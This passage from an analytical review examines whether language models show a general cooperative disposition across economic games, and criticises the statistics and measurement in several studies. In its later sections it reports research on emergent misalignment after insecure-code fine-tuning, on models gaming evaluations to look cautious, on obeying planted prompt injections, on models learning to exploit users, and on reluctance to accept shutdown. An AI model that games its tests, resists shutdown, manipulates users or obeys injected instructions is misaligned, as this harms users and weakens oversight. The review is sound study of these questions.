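Affonso also ran a principal component analysis, which is easy to mistake for the missing test. The first component accounts for 24.8% of the variance and the second for 10.1%, which Affonso considers consistent with two dimensions, prosociality and strategic competence.

The inputs can't support that interpretation. They are five measures for each game: entropy (how unpredictable the model's choices are), consistency, how often it makes its most common choice, a first-round rate, and the change at the end of the game. A model that always cooperates and a model that always defects would score the same on every measure except the first-round rate, because both are equally predictable and consistent, always make their most common choice, and don't change at the end of the game. Affonso's own label for the first component, "overall behavioural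 intensity", fits these inputs better than "prosociality" does.

There are also too few models for so many measures. Five measures for each of 38 games give up to 190 columns, but 25 models allow at most 24 components. If all 190 columns were unrelated, the first component would still account for about 7% of the variance. If the five measures in each game were identical, leaving 38 distinct columns, it would account for about 12%. The real overlap is somewhere between these extremes. The first component is therefore larger than chance would produce, so the models do differ in some general way, but the second component could easily be noise.

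Even an analysis of the right scores would have only one trial per combination for the frontier models. Claude Opus 4.6 played 72 cooperation games, which puts its overall rate between 64% and 79% with 95% confidence. That range is narrow enough to distinguish it from GPT-5 Nano. But scores for each of the ten games would rest on only about seven trials, and the noise in them would weaken every correlation. Models from the same developer are also not independent, so 25 rows contain less information than 25 unrelated people would.

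### A profile of six numbers

*Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) kept the results of each game separate. It tested 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in six games, each with ten players in two groups of five. Each model's profile consists of its average choice in each game. The last column of the table shows what a selfish player would do if it expected everyone else to do what is best for the group.

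| Game | Score | Selfish choice if the others do their part |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link | Effort | Full effort |
| Collective Risk | Contribution per round | A fair share |
| O-Ring | Units withdrawn for one's own work | The same as the others |
| Common pool | Amount taken | As much as possible |
| Common pool with sanctions | Amount taken | As much as possible, unless sanctions are likely |
| Public goods | Contribution to one's own group | Nothing |

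In Weakest-Link, players choose an effort from 0 to 10, and each earns

2 × (lowest effort among all ten players) − own effort.

If everyone chooses 10, everyone earns 10, and a player who drops to 9 earns only 9. A selfish player who trusts the others chooses 10. An altruist who expects somebody to choose 2 should also choose 2, because choosing more would lose points and help no one. High effort in this game reflects optimism about the other players rather than willingness to give up points to benefit them. But in New Zealand, people's choices in a similar game, the stag hunt, correlated with their other cooperative choices, so such a game may predict cooperativeness without directly measuring it.

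Two more of the six games have the same property. In Collective Risk, ten players each receive 10 tokens a round for ten rounds. If they contribute fewer than 100 tokens in total, there is a 50% chance that they all lose the tokens they kept. If the other nine contribute 90, a selfish player can contribute the last 10 and keep 90, or contribute nothing and keep 50 on average. In O-Ring, players pay for units from a shared pool to improve their own work, and nobody is rewarded unless both teams produce at least 50. If all ten players withdraw 6 units each, each team produces 54. If one player withdraws only 5, that player's team produces about 46 and everyone loses the reward of 20 points.

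These games also make the scores hard to read as degrees of cooperation. A player who withdraws fewer than 6 units in O-Ring lets the team down, and one who withdraws more uses up the pool for no benefit. Contributing more than the fair share in Collective Risk is equally pointless. (That share is 1 token per round. Kumar and colleagues put it at about 1.25, which would be right for eight players.)

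Only the common-pool and public goods games put self-interest in conflict with the group's interest, and the models did badly in both. In the common-pool game, ten players can each take up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100, and the experimenter triples whatever is left and divides it equally. Each token taken earns the taker a net 0.7 and reduces the other nine players' combined payoff by 2.7. Play came close to the social optimum in 0.5% of cases in this game, compared with 2.4% in the public goods game and 64% in Weakest-Link.

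Kumar and colleagues do not report how the six scores correlate, even in the appendices, but one appendix describes a pattern that would distort those correlations. Some small models chose numbers near the maximum whatever the game: an effort of 9.9 or 10 in Weakest-Link, 8.7 to 9.8 tokens per round in Collective Risk, and 9.5 to 10 tokens taken from the common pool. The first looks like cooperation, the second is wasteful and the third is greedy. A habit of choosing large numbers would therefore make effort correlate positively with taking, and could hide a cooperative disposition or look like an uncooperative one.

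Larger models played somewhat closer to the social optimum. On a scale where 0 is the social optimum and 1 is the selfish prediction, a tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) lowered the score by 0.058, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.099. The choice of game mattered far more, and scores were 0.47 lower in Weakest-Link than in the common-pool game.

### Which scores predicted teamwork

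Kumar and colleagues then had agents built on each model work in teams, sharing a limited budget, to analyze data and write a scientific report. Another AI model graded the reports. The next table shows how much each grade, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes when a game score is one standard deviation higher, with the other game scores and several measures of capability held constant.

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
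|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-Link effort | 0.02 | −0.04 | −0.10 |
| Collective Risk contribution | 0.002 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| O-Ring withdrawal | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.23 |
| Taking from the common pool | −0.07 | 0.65 | 0.04 (not significant) |
| Taking despite sanctions | 0.02 | −0.52 | 0.31 |
| Public goods contribution | −0.05 | 0.15 | −0.27 |

Models that contributed more to the public good wrote less accurate and less complete reports. This is not what we would expect if one cooperative disposition made models better teammates, because contributing would then go with higher grades and taking with lower ones. Only O-Ring withdrawals are associated with all three grades in the same direction.

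In the regression predicting quality, the two common-pool games have very large coefficients with opposite signs. Kumar and colleagues interpret the contrast as sensitivity to sanctions. A simpler explanation is that the two scores are nearly duplicates, since a model that takes a lot in one version probably takes a lot in the other. Regressions often give near-duplicates large, opposite coefficients that depend on small differences between them. When the researchers estimated the game scores separately from the team results, the coefficients shrank to 0.42 and −0.26.

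These results are also less precise than they appear. The analysis covers 3,473 experimental conditions, but each model has the same six scores in every condition, so there are only 41 profiles to compare. The equation for the grades has no term for anything else that reports from the same model share, so its intervals are probably much too narrow, and some of the smaller associations may not be real.

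### Reasoning, giving and punishing

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) follows the human research most closely. It adapts three cooperation games and three punishment games from the study that introduced the cooperative phenotype and found that cooperation and punishment formed separate factors in people. In each of four model families, Li and Shirado compared a standard model with one that reasons at length before answering. Every model made each decision 100 times.

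The table shows three of the families. The minimum offer is the smallest share the model would accept as a responder in an ultimatum game. The other columns, apart from the first, show how often it cooperated or punished.

| Model | Dictator's gift | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Minimum offer | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 95% | 96% | 10% | 13% | 98% |
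| o1 (reasoning) | 42% | 16% | 20% | 7% | 4% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47% | 96% | 100% | 9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 30% | 3% | 2% | 8% | 74% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49% | 3% | 23% | 10% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 28% | 0% | 0% | 22% | 79% | 100% |

In all four model families, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the reasoning model was less cooperative in every cooperation game. Punishment varied by family. The OpenAI and Google reasoning models punished less in all three punishment games. Those from DeepSeek and Anthropic punished less when they were the victim, but demanded higher ultimatum offers and punished more as observers. If a single disposition were behind all six decisions, they should have moved in the same direction.

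Choices in the three cooperation games don't clearly come from one disposition either. With reasoning, gifts fell by similar amounts in the OpenAI family (8 percentage points) and Claude (9 points, from 41% to 32%). But cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell by 79 points in the OpenAI family and by 4 in Claude (from 100% to 96%). DeepSeek-V3 gave away almost half its points as a dictator but cooperated in just 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. A player that prefers equal payoffs and expects the other player to defect would make both choices.

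Across all eight models, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma correlates at 0.99 with contributions to the public good. Gifts correlate at only 0.36 with cooperation and 0.46 with contributions. One factor can't reproduce these three correlations, because the public goods game would need a loading of 1.14, above the maximum of 1. But this is weak evidence against a single factor, because with eight models the 95% interval around 0.36 runs from −0.47 to 0.85, and the models come in related pairs, so they aren't fully independent.

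It isn't clear that reasoning caused these differences. Developers change other things between models, so o1 differs from GPT-4o in more than reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is the cleanest comparison, since the researchers only switched its extended thinking on or off, and its cooperation hardly changed in two of the three games. When Li and Shirado asked GPT-4o to reason in 15 steps before a public goods decision, its cooperation dropped from 96% to 33%. But in their example, the model's last step was to "ensure self-interest", which is more than neutral reflection.

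Later results don't support the claim that reasoning generally makes models less cooperative. Kumar and colleagues found no clear difference in cooperation between reasoning models and others. In Affonso's battery, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated about equally often with and without reasoning (39% and 40%). The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 (37% and 31%), the reverse of Li and Shirado's result. Most of Affonso's games were repeated, which gives even a selfish reasoning model grounds to cooperate.

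### Retaliation without a test of spite

GPT-4o punished in 98% of trials as an observer but in only 13% as the victim. In both roles, it could give up 6 points to remove 30 from the offender. A wish to retaliate would have led it to punish more as the victim. So would a dislike of being behind, because the victim had 50 points to its partner's 200, while the observer was only 30 points behind the offender. GPT-4o may instead have been enforcing a norm, or responding to wording, since the observer's prompt describes a player who "took" points and the victim's describes a partner who "didn't give" any.

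None of the three punishment games measures spite, because the model is either deciding whether to punish someone who has treated somebody badly or stating how it would respond to a low offer. The other batteries add little. Affonso included a third-party punishment game but doesn't report how often models punished in it. Kumar and colleagues let players pay 1 token to remove 2 from a member of their own group, but report only how much the models took from the pool, not what they spent on sanctions.

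LLaMA 3.3 70B's more frequent defection against cooperators isn't necessarily antisocial punishment, because defecting in a prisoner's dilemma earns a player more, whether or not it wants to harm anyone. For the same reason, the near-zero cooperation of many models after a defection is weak evidence of negative reciprocity, which by definition lowers the player's own payoff. None of the four studies includes a direct test, such as letting a model give up points to destroy those of a player who has done nothing and has no more points than the model.

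### The same game in different units

Correlations between games depend on how models rank in each game, so those rankings should not change when only the presentation does. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in which players try to minimize penalties. Each player receives a penalty of 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and the cooperator receives 10. The researchers multiplied all four penalties by the same factor, using ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. This changes the units but not the game, so a player who cares only about the penalties should behave identically at every scale.

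Five models each played against themselves, in 10,000 games altogether. The researchers also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often models cooperated when they were told they were cooperative.

| Model | Lowest rate at any scale | Highest rate at any scale | Effect of "cooperative", two smallest scales | Effect of "cooperative", larger scales |
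|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | −44 | −30 |

Grok's cooperation rate moved by 64 points, almost as much as the 70 points that separated the most and least cooperative of Affonso's 25 models. Its lowest rate was below every other model's lowest and its highest was above every other model's highest, so a change of units took it from last place to first. Other models changed less, but all five changed by more than chance would explain. Because they changed in different directions, an average over models hides much of the movement.

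At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish, and Qwen and Grok did so at the larger scales too. Han and colleagues do not claim to know why. The prompt presents the game as a criminal interrogation, so the models may have taken a "cooperative" suspect to be one who helps the police. That could explain a consistent reversal, but not why it disappeared in the other models when the penalties got larger.

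Multiplying the payoffs by 0.01 turns whole numbers into decimals, so the models may have responded to how the numbers were written rather than to their size. Most of the largest changes occurred at the small scales. The effect of scale also varied between the five languages tested, but the Arabic and Chinese prompts asked players to maximize a reward while listing penalties, which makes those versions hard to compare with the rest.

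Even so, the results create a problem for any battery of games. Grok might look uncooperative throughout a battery that uses small decimals and cooperative throughout one that uses larger whole numbers. Scores in either battery could correlate across games because the models respond differently to the numbers, even if they have no general disposition to cooperate. If the games use different units, the same sensitivity would weaken the correlations instead. Researchers could separate this sensitivity from a general disposition to cooperate by giving every model each game at several scales and checking whether its rank in one game predicts its rank in another when the units differ.

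## What counts as one subject when the players are AI agents

In a study of people, the obvious choice is to treat each person as one subject, with one row of data. The researchers who tested AI models gave each released model a row, but they could have given the same model a separate row for each set of instructions, or combined all of a developer's models into one row. This choice of what counts as one subject, called the unit of analysis, determines what a factor can mean, because correlations come from differences between rows. Even if the games are the same, a factor found among 25 models describes how those models differ, while a factor found among 100 runs of one model describes how the runs differ.

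### Six possible subjects

The table lists the main candidates. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions that precedes the user's messages, a persona is a character the model is prompted to play, and a run is one complete conversation.

| One row is | Rows differ in | What a general cooperation factor would mean |
|---|---|---|
| A model family | Developers' data, methods and aims | Some developers' models cooperate more in every game |
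| A released version | Size, date and training, as well as developer | Some versions cooperate more in every game |
| A version with a system prompt | Instructions as well as training | Some combinations cooperate more, because of the model, the prompt or both |
| A persona played by one model | The character in the prompt | The model plays some characters as more cooperative in every game |
| A single run | Chance in how the model generates text | Runs that happen to start cooperatively stay cooperative |
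| A group of interacting agents | Members and shared history | Some groups cooperate more in every game |

The right unit depends on the purpose. A company choosing a model to negotiate for it needs to know how versions differ. Once it has chosen, it needs to know whether instructions that make the model contribute more to a public good also make the model share more.

A single run can serve as a subject only if the same conversation contains all the games. If a model plays the dictator game in 100 conversations and the public goods game in 100 others, nothing connects the 17th conversation in one set with the 17th in the other, so the expected correlation is zero however cooperative the model is. But if the model plays both games in one conversation, its first choice becomes part of the text from which it generates the second, and a correlation may show only that models tend to stay consistent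 with their earlier choices.

An agent's cooperation rate depends partly on the other agents in its group. *You Only Align Once* (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B to cooperate and placed it among unmodified agents built on other models. One trained agent raised the cooperation rate among agents built on Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B from 65% to 92%. Among agents built on a Mistral model, the rate rose from 36–46% to 52–79%, with large differences between runs. Someone who scored the LLaMA agents individually would conclude that they had become more cooperative, although their model had not changed.

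That kind of cooperation may not outlast the group. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), agents first played in groups where researchers had added members that encouraged cooperation, and then made a one-shot decision. The number of such members an agent had met mostly made no difference to that decision. The best predictor was which model the agent ran on. A group's cooperation rate and a model's one-shot choices therefore measure different subjects, and a battery that mixes them would be hard to interpret.

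### When models and prompts give opposite answers

Two behaviors can correlate positively across models but negatively within each model. Suppose three models play a dictator game and a public goods game under three prompts: one to aim for equal payoffs, one neutral, and one to aim for the highest total payoff. Aiming for the highest total gives a model a reason to contribute to the public good but no reason to share as a dictator. Each cell of this invented example shows the gift and then the contribution, as percentages.

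| Model | Equality prompt | Neutral prompt | Total prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 10 | 10, 20 | 5, 30 | 10, 20 |
| B | 30, 40 | 25, 50 | 20, 60 | 25, 50 |
| C | 45, 70 | 40, 80 | 35, 90 | 40, 80 |

Across the three averages, gifts and contributions correlate at 1. Across the three prompts within any model, they correlate at −1. A researcher who treats all nine cells as subjects gets a mixture of the two. Differences between models add 2,700 to the sum of products from which the correlation comes, differences between prompts subtract 300, and the result is

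(2,700 − 300) ÷ √(1,500 × 6,000) = 0.80,

where 1,500 and 6,000 are the sums of squares for gifts and contributions. If the models' averages were a third as far apart, the two parts would cancel and the correlation would be zero. The pooled number thus depends on how varied the researcher's models and prompts happen to be. It also gives bad advice to anyone writing prompts, since in this example every prompt that raises contributions lowers gifts.

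Psychologists have the same problem with people. Peter Molenaar argued in a 2004 manifesto that psychology had neglected the individual by studying mainly differences between people. As *Ergodicity in psychology* recounts, he borrowed the idea of ergodicity from thermodynamics to make this argument. A psychological process is ergodic if variation between people has the same structure as variation within one person over time. This requires everyone to follow the same statistical process, with the same average, and that process to stay the same over time. In *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology*, Molenaar and Campbell conclude that these conditions rarely hold, and that when they don't, findings about differences between people can't be applied to individuals. The three invented models react to prompts identically, but their averages differ, and that difference alone violates the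 conditions.

Something similar happens with real models. In *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025) gave five models prompts describing personalities, such as an extremely careless and disorganized one. Models that do better on tests of general knowledge usually do better on many safety tests too. But within some models, the personality prompts changed the safety scores while hardly changing the knowledge scores. Fitz and colleagues take this as evidence that safety scores don't merely reflect capability, though capability could still account for most of the differences between models.

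### Runs, personas and versions as subjects

Much of the debate about what counts as one subject comes from studies that give personality questionnaires to AI models. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each of 17 models as an individual. They did no factor analysis because it is unclear how to construct a proper sample of models. Nobody has defined the population that the 17 models would represent, whereas a sample of British adults represents a known population.

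Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, instead treated one model as a population and each response as a person drawn from it. They collected about 400 responses from each of three OpenAI models and compared them with those of 365 British adults. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some questions every time, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the HEXACO questionnaire varied, but the first factor in each consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored statements, so it grouped statements by wording rather than by the trait they were supposed to measure.

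Runs of GPT-3.5 that scored higher on honesty-humility also scored higher on four dark traits, with correlations of about 0.4. In people, these correlations ran from −0.33 to −0.57. Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be more like one individual than a population, in which case their data couldn't reveal its traits. They expect honesty-humility and dark traits to correlate negatively even then. But that doesn't follow, because a correlation within one subject can have the opposite sign from the correlation between subjects.

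*Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) used personas to create variation. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 each answered a Big Five questionnaire as 100 personas, most of them a few sentences about a fictional person's job and hobbies. Without personas, the answers hardly varied. None of the models reproduced the five separate traits found in people. Even if one had, the factors would have described what the model associates with yoga teachers or hikers, and a different list of characters might have produced different factors. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) also used persona prompts, but questions whether they produce the kind of random individual variation that factor analysis needs.

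Personas are also a risky basis for conclusions about games. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models' self-descriptions under an assigned personality with their decisions in short scenarios. In most models, the personality showed more consistently in the self-descriptions than in the decisions. A model playing a generous character may therefore describe itself as generous without giving more.

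Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, treated each released model version as one subject. Each of 25 models from 17 developers completed a 300-item questionnaire 30 times, rating items about chatbot behavior such as refusing ambiguous requests. Contreras weighted the repeated runs so that each model counted only once, and found five factors. Averaging each model's runs into a single row of data gave the same five. Leaving out one developer at a time usually changed little, but without OpenAI's four models the verbosity factor looked quite different. Its loadings scored only 0.61 for similarity to the originals, on an index where 0.95 counts as equivalent.

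These five factors describe how models differ in what they write about themselves. Self-descriptions correlated at only 0.09, on average, with human ratings of the same models' behavior. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that 50 models that answered 45 questionnaires differed mainly along one dimension, so the number of factors also depends on which questions are asked. Neither study can show that changing one model's prompt would move its answers along the same dimensions.

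### Twenty-five models that count as ten

Weighting the runs doesn't make the models themselves independent, because models from one developer share training data, methods and decisions about how a chatbot should behave. A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how much information this costs:

effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ICC).

Here n is the number of models and m is the number of models per developer. The ICC, or intraclass correlation, measures how similar the scores of models from one developer are. It is 0 if their scores are no more alike than those of models from different developers, and 1 if their scores are identical.

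Affonso tested 25 models from seven developers, so m averages 25 ÷ 7 = 3.57. If the ICC is 0.6, which is only an illustration, the effective sample size is

25 ÷ (1 + 2.57 × 0.6) = 9.8.

The 25 models then carry about as much information as 10 independent ones. Adding models from the same seven developers would barely help, because with an ICC of 0.6 even thousands of them would carry no more information than about 12 independent models (7 ÷ 0.6). Contreras's 25 models come from 17 developers, so their effective sample size by the same formula is about 20.

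The formula assumes that every developer supplies the same number of models, but OpenAI supplied eight of Affonso's and three developers supplied one each. With unequal groups, m becomes the sum of the squared group sizes divided by n, here 143 ÷ 25 = 5.7, and the effective size drops to 6.5. The formula also applies only to averages. A test of whether two scores are correlated at all should replace the single ICC with the product of the two scores' ICCs, because similarity within developers can create a false correlation only if it affects both scores. If both ICCs are 0.6, the product is 0.36 and the effective size is about 9.

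If a correlation of 0.50 between two games came from 25 independent models, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.13 to 0.75. With nine models, the interval would run from −0.25 to 0.87, so the same correlation would be compatible with no relation between the games.

### Whether a score means the same in people and models

Comparing models with people also requires measurement invariance, which means that a score has the same relation to the trait in each population. Two subjects with the same level of the trait should then have the same chances of each score, whether they are people or models. One can express this by adding a constant to the one-factor model:

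score in game i = aᵢ + λᵢ × F + eᵢ.

The constant aᵢ is the expected score of a subject whose F is zero. If the loadings λᵢ are equal in both populations, which psychologists call metric invariance, a one-unit difference in the trait corresponds to the same difference in scores in each. Comparing average scores also requires equal constants. Suppose models and people have the same loading in a public goods game, but the constant is 20 percentage points higher for models because they tend to choose large numbers, as some of the small models in Kumar and colleagues' battery did. A model that contributes 60% would then be no more cooperative than a person who contributes 40%.

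The questionnaires that Sühr and colleagues tested were not invariant, so the same score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite, for example that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. On a five-point scale, this bias toward agreeing was 0.6 for GPT-4 and about 1.5 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, compared with roughly zero for people.

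The factor structure differed too. A model with one factor for each trait fit both groups about equally poorly, with a Tucker–Lewis index of 0.73 for GPT-4 and 0.74 for people. When the researchers divided each trait into three narrower ones, the index rose to 0.87 for people but fell to 0.45 for GPT-4. Yet a common measure of internal consistency was higher for GPT-4 (0.92) than for people (0.87). Consistent answers therefore don't show that a test measures the same trait in both populations, or that it measures any single trait.

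According to *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), a failure of invariance means that either the test is flawed or personality works differently in models, if they have one. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, describe a more basic requirement, construct equivalence, which is that a concept such as personality means the same thing for a model as for a person. This is doubtful for cooperativeness, because a person who gives away three euros in a dictator game has three euros less to spend, while a model that gives away three points loses nothing outside the game.

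Games could also fail the statistical test, both when models are compared with people and when they are compared with each other. If some of the models in Han and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma took "cooperative" to mean helping the police and others did not, the same rate of cooperation would mean different things in different models.

### Training as an experiment

Researchers can fine-tune an AI model, or train it further, on a single behavior and observe whether its other behaviors change. This is hardly possible with people, and the result bears directly on whether those behaviors have a common cause.

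The best-known result is about harmful behavior rather than cooperation. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, such as recommending that AI enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1, but weaker models hardly showed the effect, so behaviors that are linked in one model may not be linked in another.

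This looks like good evidence for a broad disposition, but the effect depended on the context of the training examples. Betley and colleagues trained other copies on the same flawed code, except that the user in each example had explicitly asked for it, say for teaching. Those copies also learned to write flawed code but did not become broadly misaligned, so that habit alone can't have caused the other changes. Betley and colleagues think the intent implied by the examples matters. The effect was also stronger when questions resembled the training data in format, so a researcher who used only one format could easily over- or underestimate how general it is.

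In *You Only Align Once*, researchers trained Qwen agents only on the Red-Black Game, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma, then tested them in Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents compete for food. They prompted both trained and untrained agents to exploit others, but the two groups behaved very differently. The researchers argue that training had created a disposition, because a measure of the trained agents' leaning toward cooperation also rose during play. But it rose by only 0.046 from −0.8, so the agents still leaned toward exploitation.

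Tennant and colleagues (2024) likewise found that what a model learned in one game carried over to similar games. *MoralReason* (2025) questions how much this proves, because the training was long and the new games were close to the old one. Transfer from a prisoner's dilemma to a dictator game would be more informative, since the dictator decides alone and has nobody to cooperate with.

Training can also create a connection that wasn't there before. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples generated from either a selfish or a moral utility function, which is a general rule for valuing outcomes. The two versions played differently across three types of game, so the experiment shows that a model can learn such a rule. It doesn't show that a single rule guided GPT-4o's choices before the training, or that such a rule explains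 why some released models cooperate more than others.

Intervening on a model without changing its training avoids this problem. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a direction in a model's internal activity, meaning a fixed pattern of numbers, and added varying amounts of it while the model chose. Adding more of it made the model cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma (a rank correlation of 0.93). In a stag hunt, however, it made the model choose the safe option over the joint project more often (−0.82). People in New Zealand who cooperated in a stag hunt also tended to cooperate in other games. If this direction represented a general disposition to cooperate, adding it should have raised cooperation in both games. Another direction in the same model might still raise cooperation in both.

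## General capability as an alternative explanation

AI models differ a great deal in general capability, meaning their overall performance on knowledge and reasoning tests. If game scores depend partly on capability, they will correlate across games even among models that are equally willing to help others.

If capability is the only thing the scores share, and it correlates with the score in game i at kᵢ, then the correlation between games i and j is kᵢ × kⱼ, as in the one-factor model but with capability in place of a cooperative disposition. Two games whose scores each correlate with capability at 0.5 correlate with each other at 0.25, and so do two games whose scores each correlate with capability at −0.5. Capability could therefore produce a positive manifold of cooperation scores by making models either more cooperative in every game or more selfish in every game. If it raises scores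 in some games and lowers them in others, it produces negative correlations between the two groups, which could hide a real disposition to cooperate.

### How capability could affect a score

The most obvious way general capability could make scores correlate across games is through understanding the rules. Suppose half of the models tested understand every game and cooperate in 90% of trials, while the other half understand none of them and choose at random. Apart from noise, scores in any two games would then have a correlation of 1, even though the models that understand the games are all equally cooperative and the others have shown no preference.

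Some games also reward a player for predicting what others will do. A capable model may send more in a trust game because it infers that this trustee will probably repay it, or join the project in a stag hunt because it infers that the others will.

A capable model is also more likely to recognize a famous game. Textbooks discuss the prisoner's dilemma at length, so a model may repeat the standard analysis instead of weighing the payoffs, or it may guess that researchers are measuring its cooperativeness and try to look good. Attempts to look good can be hard to detect. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. A check for unnatural answer patterns caught 90% of the runs when this instruction applied to a single category of harmful request, but only 35% when it applied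 to the whole test. Because the models were told to behave this way, the experiment doesn't show that models do so unprompted.

Finally, a weak model may fail to answer in the required format. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents obey malicious instructions planted in the data they read. The share of usable replies ranged from 39% to 100% across models and correlated with capability at 0.55. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave only 116 usable replies out of 300. It resisted the attack in 32% of those, but its score would be 12% if unusable replies counted as failures and 74% if they counted as successes. Counting unusable replies as defections would likewise lower weak models' scores in every game.

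Capability may lower cooperation scores when a model has to reason to find the selfish choice. In a public goods game, for example, it has to work through the payoffs to see that contributing nothing earns it the most. However, the earlier results on size and reasoning don't show a consistent effect on cooperation. Weak models can also score well because they fail at harmful tasks. AgentHarm, which gives agents such tasks, counts a failed attempt as safe. The safest of the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared on it was again Llama 3.1 8B, which had the second-lowest score on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions.

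The effect of capability can reverse between similar settings. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) trained 11 small models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices or agreement with their political views, and measured how far each model learned to exploit those users. More capable models learned to exploit users less when they played a therapist (a correlation of −0.63 with capability), but more when they gave general advice (0.90) or discussed politics (0.76). If these settings were games in a battery, capability would make the first score correlate negatively with the other two.

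### The general factor in capability tests

There is good evidence that capability behaves much like a single factor. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports a general factor that accounted for 66% of the variance in the test scores of 591 models. In people, the general factor of intelligence typically accounts for 40% to 50%. Ilić and Gignac caution that the models' tests resembled one another more than human intelligence tests do, which probably inflated the figure.

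Later analyses give even higher shares. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten tests, and *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that the first component explains 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five tests. These percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests and models, so they don't show that the factor is growing stronger. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors instead of one in 29 models' scores on a more varied set of 27 tasks.

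A strong capability factor is a problem for any test meant to measure something else. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this problem in tests of AI safety. It combined each model's results on 12 capability tests into one score, using the first principal component, and correlated that score with the results of safety tests. Many of the correlations were high. MT-Bench, which grades how well a chatbot's answers suit human preferences, correlated with the capability score at 0.79. A typical capability test would correlate with that score at about 0.84 (the square root of the 71% of variance that the component explains), so MT-Bench measured capability nearly as well as the capability tests did.

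Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety gains. A developer could do the same with cooperativeness by training a larger model that understands the games better and reporting its higher scores as an improvement in character.

### Thirty-seven behaviors and one component

The batteries of games don't provide the correlations needed to test whether capability explains cooperation scores. The closest evidence comes from *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), which looked for a general factor in how models behave when honesty or restraint means giving something up. It tested 24 models from nine developers on 904 scenarios covering 37 behaviors, such as honesty, protecting privacy and not seeking power. In one scenario, a user claims impressive business experience to pressure the model into approving a company's hopeless finances.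 Claude Opus 4.5 scored each conversation from 1 to 5, with 5 for ideal behavior.

The 37 scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.54, and 95.3% of the correlations were positive. The first principal component explained 60.2% of the variance and the second 7.8%. In a parallel analysis, only the first explained more variance than would be expected from random data. Petrova and Burden compare this component to general intelligence and suggest that alignment (roughly, whether a model behaves as people intend) may be just as unified.

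None of the scenarios is an economic game, and few of the behaviors involve giving something up to benefit another player. The closest behavior is multi-agent coordination (defined as appropriate behavior around other agents), which had a loading of 0.86.

Self-preservation was the only behavior with a negative loading (−0.11). Petrova and Burden's scoring guide gives a 5 to models that support keeping a switch to shut them down, so a negative loading means that the models with the best overall scores accepted shutdown slightly less readily. Petrova and Burden interpret it the opposite way, as a tension between self-preservation and alignment, with better-aligned models less inclined to protect themselves. With only 24 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.49 to 0.30, so the safest conclusion is that no relation is visible in these data.

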